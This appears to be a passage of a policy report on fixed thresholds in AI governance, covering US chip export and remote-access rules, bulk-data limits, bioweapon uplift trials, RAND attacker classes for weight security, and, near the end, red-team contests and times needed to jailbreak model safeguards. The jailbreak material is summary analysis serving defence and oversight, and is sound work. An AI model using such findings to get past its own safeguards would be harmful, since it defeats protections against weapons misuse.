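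The remote-access rule, in force since 19 November 2026, replaces the purpose test with a fixed amount. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that an exporter needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go into a data centre that provides more than 12,000,000 TPP to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. Data centres that already serve such customers above the limit have 90 days to get a licence. BIS's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) attributes the text to the Treasury and the National Security Council, and says the rule aims to stop companies from using remote access to get around existing restrictions.

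The limit is equivalent to about 760 H100s, roughly a tenth of the size at which the 2025 guidance recommended extra scrutiny. In its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the Chinese developer DeepSeek said it had trained V3 on 2,048 H800s. That cluster has a TPP of about 32 million, and training took just under two months. A data centre slightly below the limit could have done the same work in about five months. The limit would therefore delay training on that scale but not prevent it. A model that needed thirty times as much computing would take more than twelve years.

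Data centres that share their work over a network count as one. Three unconnected data centres could each rent 750 H100s to Chinese customers without a licence, although a developer would struggle to train a single model across them. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the computing they provide to Chinese customers from the rest.

Other parts of the rule still depend on judgement. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports an exemption for systems that recommend products or posts, so whether the same chips need a licence depends on what the customer does with them. Exporters also need licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the recipient has its headquarters in the United States. The stated reason is "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion",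 a standard as loose as the risk standards in privacy law. US officials suspect one Singapore company, Megaspeed, of passing on Nvidia chips.

### The effect on Chinese developers

Supporters and critics of the controls both cite DeepSeek, whose models came close to the best American ones in January 2025. Critics concluded that the controls had failed, or had even made Chinese engineers more efficient. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that month in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that DeepSeek's chips seemed to be a mix of types that BIS had not yet restricted, types shipped before BIS restricted them, and smuggled ones. He argued that DeepSeek would probably have had a full set of H100s without the controls.

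Amodei is right that V3 is a poor test of the later limits, because Nvidia could legally sell the H800 to China until the 2023 revision. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) also reports, citing unnamed sources, that the Chinese developer Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to Nvidia chips abroad.

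Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, called the controls "a failure" in May 2025. He said that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 to 50 per cent in four years and that the controls had encouraged Chinese competitors. Nvidia wants to sell chips and Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, so both executives have a commercial interest in the controls.

The two arguments are compatible, since a shortage of chips can slow Chinese developers now and still give Huawei the customers it needs to catch up later. There is fairly good evidence of a shortage but only thin evidence that it has made Chinese models much weaker, because nobody can observe what the same companies would have built with unlimited chips.

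### The limit on exporting model weights

In January 2025, BIS also applied a fixed quantity to AI models. Its AI Diffusion Rule created a new control on weights, the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model. The rule would have required a licence to export the weights of a closed-weight model (one whose weights the developer has not published) if training had taken at least 10^26 operations. BIS exempted closed models less powerful than the best open-weight model.

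An H100 working at 40 per cent of its top speed performs about 4 × 10^14 operations a second, so 20,000 of them would take nearly five months to reach the limit. A limit on operations appealed to regulators because developers know, at least roughly, how many operations a model will take to train before they start, but cannot know then whether it will help someone build a weapon.

The limit came with security conditions. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, countries and companies that accepted safety and security measures would get access to the most advanced American models and to large clusters of chips. For example, companies from the United States and certain allies could have stored restricted weights in many other countries without a separate licence if they met standards for protecting those weights. BIS also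 gave most countries an allocation of chips, measured in TPP. Licensed sales to a company without special authorisation would count against its host country's allocation.

BIS announced on 13 May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, two days before most of it was due to apply. According to Miller & Chevalier's *Trade Compliance Flash*, the chip controls returned to what they had been in December 2024. The formal repeal came only in November 2026, with the remote-access rule. Until then, BIS's official list of red flags still included a warning to cloud companies about model weights above a limit that BIS was not enforcing.

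No exporter ever had to comply with the limit of 10^26 operations, so there is no record of how companies would have responded. DeepSeek's V3 suggests that the limit would soon have become outdated. Training V3 took about 3 × 10^24 operations, a thirtieth of the limit, by the usual estimate of six operations per active parameter per training token. An American company that matched this efficiency could have exported the weights of a similar closed model without a licence under this control.

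### Counting people in bulk personal data

The Justice Department's bulk-data rule took effect in April 2025. It covers certain commercial dealings that would give Americans' personal data to China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela, or to people and companies tied to them, including companies at least half owned from those countries and those companies' foreign employees. The rule, *Access To U.S. Sensitive Personal Data And Government-Related Data*, sets the following limits, counted over twelve months for each pair of parties.

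| Type of data | The rule applies above |
|---|---|
| Human genomes | 100 people |
| Other biological profiles, such as a person's proteins | 1,000 people |
| Fingerprints, face scans and other biometric identifiers | 1,000 people |
| Precise locations | 1,000 devices |
| Health | 10,000 people |
| Personal finances | 10,000 people |
| Linked identifiers, such as a name with a passport number | 100,000 people |

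The limits on bulk personal data apply "regardless of whether the data is anonymized, pseudonymized, de-identified, or encrypted". An American hospital therefore may not sell a file on 20,000 patients to a company in Shanghai, even if an expert has certified the file as de-identified under HIPAA.

During the consultation, several commenters asked for an exemption for data that met HIPAA's expert standard or a similar one. The Department of Justice refused in *Preventing Access to U.S. Sensitive Personal Data and Government-Related Data* (2025), because hostile states may be able to re-identify the data. It cited journalists who had obtained 3.6 billion location points, tied to advertising codes instead of names, from a data broker. The journalists reconstructed the movements of tens of thousands of security and military officials and could work out where they lived and worked.

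The Justice Department assumes that the recipient may be working for a state, which can combine the file with other databases it has bought or stolen and wait for better re-identification methods. It therefore rejects privacy law's assumption that data is safe to pass on once it counts as anonymous. Under the EDPB's draft, an organisation can rule out intelligence agencies that are unlikely to get the data, but the Justice Department does not allow this when the buyer is in China.

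Contracts with suppliers, employees and investors can still go ahead if the American company follows security requirements from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). A company may, for example, hire a Chinese contractor to maintain its patient database, but it has to control access to its systems and also protect the data itself by masking it, encrypting it or using other privacy techniques. The Department of Justice says that encryption "is not a panacea", since the company must also keep the key away from the contractor. Ordinary data sales are not allowed on these terms and would need a licence or an exemption.

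Anonymisation can therefore help a company to comply, but it no longer takes the data outside the rule. The techniques must "fully and effectively" prevent access to identifiable data, but the rule does not set a success rate or a budget for testing them against a state, so a company that masks its patient records still has to judge what Chinese intelligence could do with them.

The Department has only a rough basis for the limits. It ranked the types of data by sensitivity and set their limits a factor of ten apart because it considered anything finer too speculative. It also argued that a small sample can reveal a lot about a whole population. That is also true of a sample of 1,000, so the argument does not explain why the limit for health data is 10,000.

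Because the rule counts each pair of parties separately, fifty American companies could each give the same Chinese buyer the genomes of 99 people without exceeding the limit. The buyer would then have 4,950 genomes. The Department used this example to explain why it would not raise the limits, but the example describes what the present limits already allow. The rule also excludes publicly available data, so it would apparently not apply if the hospital put its file on a public website for free, where anyone in Shanghai could download it.

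### What a fixed quantity costs

Fixed quantities are easy to check. A laboratory can measure a chip's TPP and a clerk can count patients, whereas Google and the European Commission spent months arguing about whether a red team had succeeded. Fixed quantities are also hard to dispute, partly because there is little reasoning behind them to challenge. The Justice Department twice asked commenters for evidence supporting other limits, but they offered only preferences.

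The main weakness of a fixed limit is that a company can stay below it and give up very little. A chip with a TPP of 4,700 is about 2 per cent slower than one with 4,800, and the buyer can make up the difference by buying more chips. Seven H20s have a higher combined TPP than one H100. They use more power and are harder to program as a group, but a buyer with enough money can accept that, whereas no budget is enough to try every 128-bit key. A limit on each chip mostly makes computing more expensive, so its effect depends on how much the attacker can spend, which a fixed quantity leaves out.

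A limit on a total is harder to escape by using more chips, because every extra chip counts towards it. This makes the remote-access rule harder to escape than the chip limits, though a customer can still split its work between unconnected data centres, just as a buyer of genomes can use many sellers.

Fixed quantities also go out of date, and changing them takes a new rule. BIS took a year to close the gap that allowed exports of the A800. The Justice Department says it will watch the technology and could change its limits through further rulemaking. The Diffusion Rule exempted models weaker than the best open-weight one, a threshold that would have risen without a new rule as open-weight models improved. But applying that exemption would have required comparing what the models could do, and the main attraction of counting operations was that it avoided that kind of judgement.

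## Defining and measuring meaningful uplift

AI developers' own safety frameworks require them to judge whether a model gives a weapon maker "meaningful" or "significant" uplift, a judgement that a limit on training operations avoids. Most uplift testing concerns biological weapons, which could kill the most people.

### Four choices in the wording

Suppose a student with a chatbot writes a better plan for a laboratory experiment than a student with a search engine. Whether that counts as meaningful uplift depends on who gets the help, what tools they would otherwise use, which task the test measures, and how large the improvement has to be.

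Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July, sets separate thresholds, CB-1 and CB-2, for two kinds of people. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with "basic technical backgrounds", such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use a known type of weapon. CB-2 concerns new weapons and a well-resourced team, such as one with millions of dollars and recent PhD graduates from leading programmes. To reach it, a model must be able to replace an expert whom the team would otherwise have to recruit from a few hundred leading specialists.

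OpenAI's thresholds also separate novices from experts. Under its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with Californian and EU rules, a model reaches Tier 2 if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known threats. Minor help to experts is Tier 1, and helping an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat is Tier 3. OpenAI's older *Preparedness Framework* uses the Tier 2 wording for its High level. OpenAI does not deploy a model at that level until it has sufficiently reduced the risk.

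The choice of comparison can matter as much as the choice of person. OpenAI compares a novice who has the model with a novice who has unlimited access to the tools of 2021, before chatbots were common. If it compared each model with the previous one, many small improvements might never cross the threshold. Anthropic uses a world with only the best AI models of 2023 as its comparison for CB-2. Its wording for CB-1 specifies no comparison.

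California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, excludes information that is already publicly available in similar form from a source other than an AI model. A developer therefore cannot excuse its model because a rival's chatbot gives the same answer. Meta's February 2025 framework came close to allowing that excuse, because it reserved its highest tier for a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. A model would not meet that condition if another company's model could enable the same scenario.

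The test in Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework is whether uplift to actors with low to medium resources would add expected harm on a severe scale. Applying it requires estimating how many people would try to cause such harm, as well as how much the model would help them. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI covers the whole chain from designing a weapon to using it.

| Framework or law | Who gets help | Compared with | Task | How much help |
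|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, CB-1 | People with basic technical training | Not stated | Making and using a known type of weapon | "Significantly help" |
| Anthropic, CB-2 | A well-resourced team | The best AI of 2023 | Designing and using a new weapon | Replaces a world-leading specialist |
| OpenAI, Tier 2 | Novices with basic training | The tools of 2021 | Creating a known threat | "Meaningful" assistance |
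| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Actors with low to medium resources | Not stated | Reference scenarios | Adds expected harm on a severe scale |
| Meta, 2025, highest tier | The actor in each scenario | Other available means, by implication | A catastrophic scenario | "Uniquely enable" |
| California, SB 53 | Anyone | Public sources other than AI models | Creating or releasing a weapon | Expert-level help that materially contributes to the harm |
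| EU code | Malicious actors | Not stated | Any stage from design to use | "Significantly" lowers barriers or raises impact |

New York's RAISE Act adds little to this list. The legislature passed it in 2025 with a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries, twice California's. The governor signed it that December on the understanding that amendments would bring it close to California's law.

None of these texts quantifies the help a model provides. California's figures of 50 deaths and a billion dollars measure the damage, so a company still has to decide how much a model must contribute before the contribution is "material".

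Under the EU code, testers should also draw out the model's abilities with the same skill that people misusing it would realistically have, for example in writing prompts or adding software tools. This makes the tester's skill part of the attacker model. A test run by experts exaggerates the help that novices would get if they give up after two bad answers, while a test run by untrained students understates the help available to attackers who would spend months practising. OpenAI treats the result of any single attempt to draw out a model's abilities as a lower bound.

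### Questions, plans and laboratories

The easiest tests to run are written questions set by experts. A company can put them to every new model within hours, and the best models already outscore specialists on questions about virology and laboratory methods. But these tests don't show whether a novice could use the answers. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, point out that a novice may not recognise a wrong answer or know what to ask next. The tests also don't measure manual skill.

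In a planning trial, one group of people gets the model, a control group does not, and graders compare what each group writes. Anthropic ran such a trial before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), groups of eight to ten contractors had up to two days to draft a complete plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources, while the others also had a version of Claude without its safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric. The Institute listed no such trial at the six other companies it examined.

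The control group scored 25 per cent on average and the group with Opus 4 scored 63 per cent, about 2.5 times as much. Under Anthropic's rough model of the potential harm, a fivefold improvement was a significant additional risk and 2.8-fold or less was acceptable, so Opus 4 was within the acceptable range. But according to a summary of Anthropic's *System card* for Claude Opus 4 (2025), the company could not rule out that the model had crossed its threshold, and released it with stricter ASL-3 safeguards.

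That caution was sensible, because groups of this size cannot distinguish a ratio of 2.5 from one of 2.8. The ratio would have been 2.8 if the control group had scored 22.5 per cent instead of 25, which in a group of nine would take only one person scoring about 23 points lower. No model could have reached the fivefold upper limit in this trial, because a perfect score is only four times the control group's 25 per cent.

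### Ratios and differences

The same ratio can describe very different amounts of harm. If we treat the two scores as chances of success, we can compare them with those for a much harder task, on which AI raises the chance from 1 to 2.5 per cent.

| | Easier task | Harder task |
|---|---|---|
| Success without AI | 25% | 1% |
| Success with AI | 63% | 2.5% |
| Ratio | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Difference | 38 points | 1.5 points |
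| Extra successes in 1,000 attempts | 380 | 15 |
| People needed in each group to detect it | About 25 | About 1,300 |

If the number of attempts stays the same, the extra harm depends on the difference between the success rates with and without AI. A ratio is useful to someone who has a good estimate of the existing risk and wants to know how much AI would multiply it. For biological terrorism that estimate is poor, so we can infer little from "2.5 times" alone about how many people are in danger.

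The last row assumes a trial with a 90 per cent chance of detecting a real effect. Companies prefer easier tasks because they require fewer participants. A test on which a quarter of novices succeed can give a clear answer with 50 people, whereas a realistic one, on which almost everyone fails, needs thousands. The harder task may still matter more, because 15 extra successes would be a catastrophe if each could kill a million people.

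The example also makes the planning trial look more informative than it is. A score of 63 per cent on a rubric is not a 63 per cent chance of making a weapon, and a plan can score well overall yet contain one mistake that ruins it. Anthropic later began counting such mistakes. In its April 2026 trial for Claude Mythos Preview, protocols written with the model averaged 4.3 critical failures, against 5.6 and 6.6 in the comparison groups, according to the third-party summary *Section 2*.

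### The trial with 153 novices

Hong and colleagues tested what people could do in a real laboratory. They recruited 153 people in the Boston area, mostly undergraduates with very little laboratory experience, and gave each of them four hours of training in using language models. They then randomly assigned 77 to work with AI and the internet, and 76 to work with the internet alone. The AI group could use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

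Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants had 39 four-hour sessions. They used harmless materials to work on five tasks that together resemble producing a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers gave them goals but no instructions, and the staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them. The main outcome was success at all three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus.

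| Outcome | With AI | Internet only | Ratio | 95% interval for the ratio | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three central tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 0.79 | 0.24–2.62 | 0.759 |
| Cell culture, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 | | 0.059 |
| Cell culture, regular attenders | 79.7% | 62.5% | 1.28 | | 0.025 |
| "Typical" task, pooled estimate | | | 1.42 | 0.74–2.62 | |

P is the chance of a result at least this favourable to AI if AI made no difference. By convention, researchers call a result significant if P is below 0.05.

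AI made no significant difference to the main outcome. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, but none of those differences was significant when Hong and colleagues included all participants. The result for regular attenders is weaker evidence than its P value suggests, because participants chose whether to keep attending and the researchers did not adjust for testing several outcomes.

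The partial results are better evidence of a modest benefit. The AI group succeeded at cell culture about six days earlier. When Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. Their pooled estimate across all five tasks suggests that AI makes success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. However, they chose that analysis after seeing how few people had finished, and its interval includes the possibility of no effect.

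Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because it is easier to learn a hand movement by watching it. The AI group's belief that the models were helping weakened between the second and eighth weeks, while the internet group increasingly believed that AI would have helped. On the DNA task, the models often suggested the wrong sequences and materials.

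### What a trial of this size can rule out

Hong and colleagues planned the trial assuming that 18.8 per cent of the internet group and 40.4 per cent of the AI group would complete the central tasks. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 12 and 27 per cent for the same groups. Both sets of figures were much too high. There were only nine successes in total, which left the trial with about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73 per cent chance of detecting a tripling.

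A difference in percentage points is easier to estimate within limits. A standard calculation based on the nine successes suggests that the true effect is probably between a loss of about 10 points and a gain of about 7. For these tasks and models, that is good evidence against the 22-point gain the researchers had planned for. It does not exclude a rise from 7 to 13 per cent, which would double the number of novices who succeed. The trial could therefore reassure a company that set its limit at a 20-point gain, but not one that set it at a doubling of the success rate.

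It is also hard to judge whether the result overstates or understates the danger from a real attacker. The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, and participants never had to combine the steps into one project, so a real attempt would be harder. But participants could not study at home or ask anyone for help, and 40 per cent of the AI group never showed a model a picture of their work. Someone with a year would probably learn to use the models better, though heavier users in the trial did no better at cell culture. Hong and colleagues warn against using their figures as a worst-case estimate.

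The models have also changed since the trial ended in August 2025. By the time the results came out in February 2026, the companies had newer ones. In autumn 2026 Anthropic published system cards, its reports on the testing of new models, for Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2 within about ten weeks. An eight-week trial of each would have been out of date before anyone had analysed it. Results about people may stay valid for longer. If novices fail mainly because they cannot keep cells alive, a model with more knowledge of virology will not help them much, but one that uses a camera to correct their technique might.

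### From uplift to expected harm

No trial measures harm directly. To get from a success rate to a number of deaths, someone has to multiply it by several other quantities:

Expected harm per year = number of capable actors × attempts per actor × chance of success × damage per success

A 2025 model by Luca Righetti, a senior author of the laboratory trial, extends the attempt-times-success formula that privacy experts use. Published with the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, it concerns a lone attacker with a science degree. Righetti supposed that AI enabled a further 10 per cent of such graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza, and estimated that the annual chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker would rise from 0.15 to 1 per cent. That increase would cause an expected 12,000 or so deaths a year, or $100 billion in damage. Since the chance rises by 0.85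 percentage points, the figures imply that an average epidemic of this kind would kill about 1.4 million people.

The inputs are of very uneven quality:

| Input | Where an estimate can come from |
|---|---|
| Number of capable actors | Counts of graduates, then a judgement about which of them have enough skill |
| Attempts per actor | A few historical cases and expert opinion |
| Chance of success without AI | Expert opinion, with some evidence from laboratory trials |
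| Increase in that chance from AI | Trials on substitute tasks |
| Damage per success | Past epidemics and expert opinion |

Randomised experiments measure only one of the model's inputs, the increase from AI, and they measure it on substitute tasks. The model multiplies its inputs, so their errors multiply too. If the number of attempts and the damage could each be ten times higher or lower than estimated, the expected harm could be a hundred times higher or lower, even if a trial measured the increase from AI perfectly.

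The trial by Hong and colleagues gives some reason to doubt the 10-point increase for the models of mid-2025, since its interval ends at about 7. But it cannot show whether AI would encourage more people to try, because participants in a trial are assigned to attempt the task. If a chatbot makes a weapon look achievable, the number of attempts could double while the success rate stays the same, which would double the expected harm.

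The model is still useful because people who use it have to state where they disagree. Two experts who both call the risk "significant" may have estimates of the number of attempts that differ a hundredfold. The model also shows that Google DeepMind's wording, which refers to expected harm, requires more guesswork than OpenAI's, which refers only to assistance.

### From novices to expert teams

Companies have largely stopped waiting for proof that their best models help novices before applying safeguards. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent*, published when the product launched in July 2025, says the company did "not have definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but applied the High safeguards as a precaution. Anthropic now treats its leading models as having CB-1 capabilities. The laboratory trial's null result therefore did not lead either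 company to loosen its safeguards, which is reasonable given how much the trial left open.

The harder decisions concern skilled teams, who may gain more from the same model than students do because they can spot its mistakes and ask precise questions. In September 2026, Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*. The case shows that trained people seek this kind of help, but not how much they gained from it.

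A randomised trial with such people is difficult because few have the right skills and their time is expensive. Anthropic instead asks small expert teams to use a model on a hard research problem and has other experts grade the reports. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the system card's results for Mythos 5.2. The graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for Opus 5.5. In one scenario, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished within 16 hours without Mythos 5.2, as did 14 of 16 in another.

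The large gain those figures suggest rests on opinions about what would have happened without the model, because there was no control group. Such opinions can be badly wrong. In a 2025 randomised trial by the research group METR, 16 experienced programmers thought AI had made them about 20 per cent faster, but it had made them 19 per cent slower. Today's models are much better, but people can still misjudge how much a model helps them.

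But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic described "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment", such as overestimating how new a minor variation was. It concluded that Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2. Anthropic had reached the same conclusion about Opus 5.5 in that model's *System Card* (2026), because it still had several of the weaknesses that kept Mythos 5.1 below the threshold.

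A model can save a team three weeks without being able to replace a world-leading specialist, so the two kinds of evidence are compatible. Whether the model crosses a threshold depends on which of these the threshold requires. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the earlier wording of Anthropic's CB-2 threshold concerned help to "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". The requirement that the model replace a leading specialist dates from 26 May 2026. Weeks later, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 did not cross the new threshold, though it called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and thought that the model without safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors".

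A reader could reasonably think that such a model had crossed the earlier threshold. ConductAtlas reports that Anthropic considers the new wording a clarification, and Anthropic writes in its changelog that the revision was meant "to better track the threat model of concern". One argument for the change is that a team of experts gets some help from almost any good tool, so a threshold that counts all significant help might not distinguish a dangerous model from a useful one. The new wording is more specific about the actor, the task and the comparison, but it also makes the threshold harder to reach, which benefits Anthropic, the company that wrote it.

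### Companies as judges of their own limits

Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 is probably below CB-2, but objects that Anthropic never said what result would have put the model above it. A result of fifteen working days didn't, and nobody outside the company knows whether 30 would. Without a number fixed in advance, each model can be slightly better than the last and still pass. Mowshowitz also doubts that this method would catch a sudden jump in ability before it happened.

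Outside reviewers have trouble checking the decisions. MCNAIR reviewed the decision on Mythos 5.1 from public evidence and pointed out that it depends on tests that need many human experts, which outsiders cannot easily repeat. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that the new system of risk reports still relies largely on what the company reports about itself. The laws do little to change this, since California lets developers choose their own thresholds and assessments.

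Anthropic concedes part of the criticism. It acknowledges in its policy that it cannot yet specify in detail which tests will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold, and that developers may differ greatly on what makes a good risk assessment. It would prefer third parties to decide which safety arguments are adequate, ideally for all frontier developers at once. In the meantime, it provides for external review of its risk reports.

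OpenAI holds that no single score should decide whether a model has crossed a risk threshold. It sets performance levels for its automated tests in advance, but uses them mainly to rule this out. If a model exceeds those levels, the company consults experts and makes what it calls a "holistic judgment". If it cannot rule out that the model has crossed the threshold, it may treat the model as though it has. It applied similar reasoning to hacking in August 2026, when it announced that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in its Astra model, a higher level than it had assigned to any earlier model.

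Treating doubt as a reason for safeguards is a good rule when the safeguards cause little disruption. It becomes harder to follow when they block legitimate biologists or delay a release, and the company then has a financial reason to find the evidence reassuring. Setting a numerical threshold before the test would limit that temptation. The threshold also has to suit the test. In the Opus 4 trial, the control group scored too high for a fivefold improvement to be possible.

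## Attacker tiers and red-team effort for AI safeguards

When a developer concludes that a model could significantly help someone make a weapon, it must keep people from stealing the weights, since a thief can run the model without the developer's filters. It must also keep ordinary users from getting dangerous help from the version on sale. No safeguard stops everyone, so the developer has to decide which attackers each one must stop.

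### RAND's attacker classes

For theft, several policies borrow a scale from the research institute RAND, which sorted attacks into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5 (RAND, 2024). *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a later RAND study of how to protect research ideas, uses the same definitions.

| Class | People | Time | Budget up to | Typical attackers |
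|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One, with limited security expertise | Several days | $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers |
| OC2 | One capable professional | Several weeks | $10,000 | Individual professional hackers |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | $1 million | Criminal groups, terrorists, industrial spies, insiders |
| OC4 | 100, with varied skills | A year | $10 million | Many foreign intelligence agencies |
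| OC5 | 1,000, with skills years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | The few top-priority operations of the most capable states |

Each attacker class, OC1 to OC5, has a matching security level, SL1 to SL5. RAND says a system at SL3, for example, "can likely thwart" an OC3 attack. It is more cautious about SL5, where a system "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most OC5 operations.

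In these classes, RAND specifies the attacker's staff, time and money much more precisely than the ICO or the EDPB does, but it puts no number on "likely". It also warns that its estimates are for a single operation, so the chance that at least one succeeds rises with the number of attempts. The leading states can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year. If ten of those targeted the same developer, and its defences had a 95 per cent chance of stopping each one, there would be a 40 per cent chance that at least one succeeded.

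RAND based the levels on expert opinion. It interviewed 32 people, 14 of them senior staff at AI companies, and collected estimates of how feasible 38 attack methods were for each class of attacker. A defence generally belongs to the lowest level at which the attack it counters becomes feasible. The experts agreed much more about weak attackers than about strong ones. Many with a national security background said that most state attacks they knew of had never become public. The top two levels are therefore hard to check, and there is no public contest like the one that settled how strong DES was.

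An attacker's budget can also be a poor guide to the danger. A state that already has the tools and access pays only the extra cost of one more operation. Experts consulted by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues considered several kinds of attack feasible even for OC1, the lowest tier, because these attacks exploit mistakes by the defender's staff.

### The levels in company policies and the EU code

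Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework recommends security at roughly RAND's SL2 for a model that gives significant help with biological or chemical weapons, and higher RAND levels for models that greatly speed up AI research. The 2025 frameworks of OpenAI and Meta describe security measures without tying them to a RAND level. Under the EU's code of practice, each developer states which attackers its security should stop, and these must include insiders as well as outsiders who do not work for a state.

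Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard, for models with dangerous biological capabilities, defines attackers by group rather than by budget. Anthropic listed the groups in version 2.2 of its policy (May 2025) and aimed to be "highly protected" against those in scope.

| In scope | Out of scope |
|---|---|
| Hacktivists, criminal hackers, terrorists and corporate espionage teams | About ten non-state groups with state-level resources that can develop new kinds of attack |
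| State programmes that use broad, untargeted methods | State programmes that specifically target Anthropic |
| Employees without access to systems that process the weights | Employees who have such access or can request it, and insiders working for a state |

Anthropic's standard is close to RAND's SL3, so it is more demanding than SL2, the level Google DeepMind recommends for a similar danger. Anthropic's standard covers a terrorist group with ten professionals and $1 million, which SL2 is not expected to stop.

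Anthropic excluded the strongest attackers because it expected testing to confirm that the model would not meaningfully increase their ability to do harm. Its reasoning was presumably that a capable state does not need a chatbot to build a weapon. This uplift argument covers only what the state itself would do with the stolen weights, not what could happen if the state passes them on or if someone steals them again from a less careful owner.

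### The exclusion of insiders

The last row of the table dates from 14 May 2025, eight days before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model under ASL-3. Until then the policy had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The new version excluded all "sophisticated" insiders and defined them by their access, regardless of skill. That definition includes an engineer who can request access to a system that processes weights, but not a skilled hacker in the accounts department, who counts as a basic insider.

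Anthropic called the change "a minor revision". It argued that the main biological danger at this level comes from many people using an unguarded model, and that a flaw in the filters is more likely to allow this than theft. Only a few employees could steal the weights, so in Anthropic's view these employees hardly affected the risk.

Critics replied that nobody outside the company knew how many employees had such access, and that a large share of the technical staff might have it. They also pointed out that criminal hackers, who remain in scope, often break in by taking over an employee's account. If that employee's access is enough to steal the weights, a company needs protection against the employee to be well protected against the hackers. Because of the timing, some critics suspected that Anthropic had not met the old standard.

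A later dispute concerned the cloud companies whose data centres run Anthropic's models. One critic argued that their executives had the access and motive to steal the weights, and that counting them as insiders would exclude thousands of people instead of a hundred or fewer. Anthropic's security staff answered that ASL-3 protections also applied in partners' data centres. A senior employee took "sophisticated insiders" to mean people with authorised access to the weights and doubted that the partners had thousands of them. The employee could not explain why the policy referred to access to systems instead.

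Anthropic's argument is fairly good for the danger it had in mind, an amateur trying to make a biological weapon. But it poorly defined who was excluded, since informed readers disagreed about the number of excluded people by a factor of at least twenty. When the company activated ASL-3, it said it would keep improving its defences against more sophisticated insiders.

Anthropic rewrote the whole policy in February 2026. According to GovAI, the new version still commits the company to at least ASL-3 protections for models that reach the chemical and biological thresholds, whatever competitors do. The rewrite turned some of the company's other commitments into recommendations for the whole industry.

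### The effort behind a red-team result

Someone who cannot steal a model's weights can try to get past its filters with a jailbreak, an input that makes the model answer a request it should refuse. A universal jailbreak works on almost any question. Universal jailbreaks matter most for weapons, because an amateur would need help with many steps.

Anthropic describes the misuse part of its ASL-3 standard as mainly a defence against people with "relatively modest resources and expertise". Red-teaming has to show that realistic attackers are "highly unlikely" to consistently extract seriously dangerous information. In a footnote to version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic left open the hours of red-teaming, the level of access and the pass mark, because they depend on how quickly the company can notice and fix a jailbreak. That is reasonable, since a jailbreak that works for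 an hour is much less useful to an attacker than one that works for a month. But it means outsiders have to judge each test by the effort behind it.

Anthropic has disclosed the red-team effort for some tests. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest in which people tried to get ten forbidden questions answered. Anthropic then opened a revised system to the public for a week. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, measures how long its experts need to get past a model's safeguards. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) compares this time for two models released six months apart.

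| Test | People | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's first contest, prizes up to $15,000 | 183 | Over 3,000 hours in two months | No universal jailbreak |
| Anthropic's public test, February 2025 | 339 | About 3,700 hours in a week | Four people passed every stage, one of them with a universal jailbreak |
| UK institute, earlier model | Its own experts | About 10 minutes | Universal jailbreak |
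| UK institute, later model | Its own experts | Over 7 hours | Universal jailbreak |

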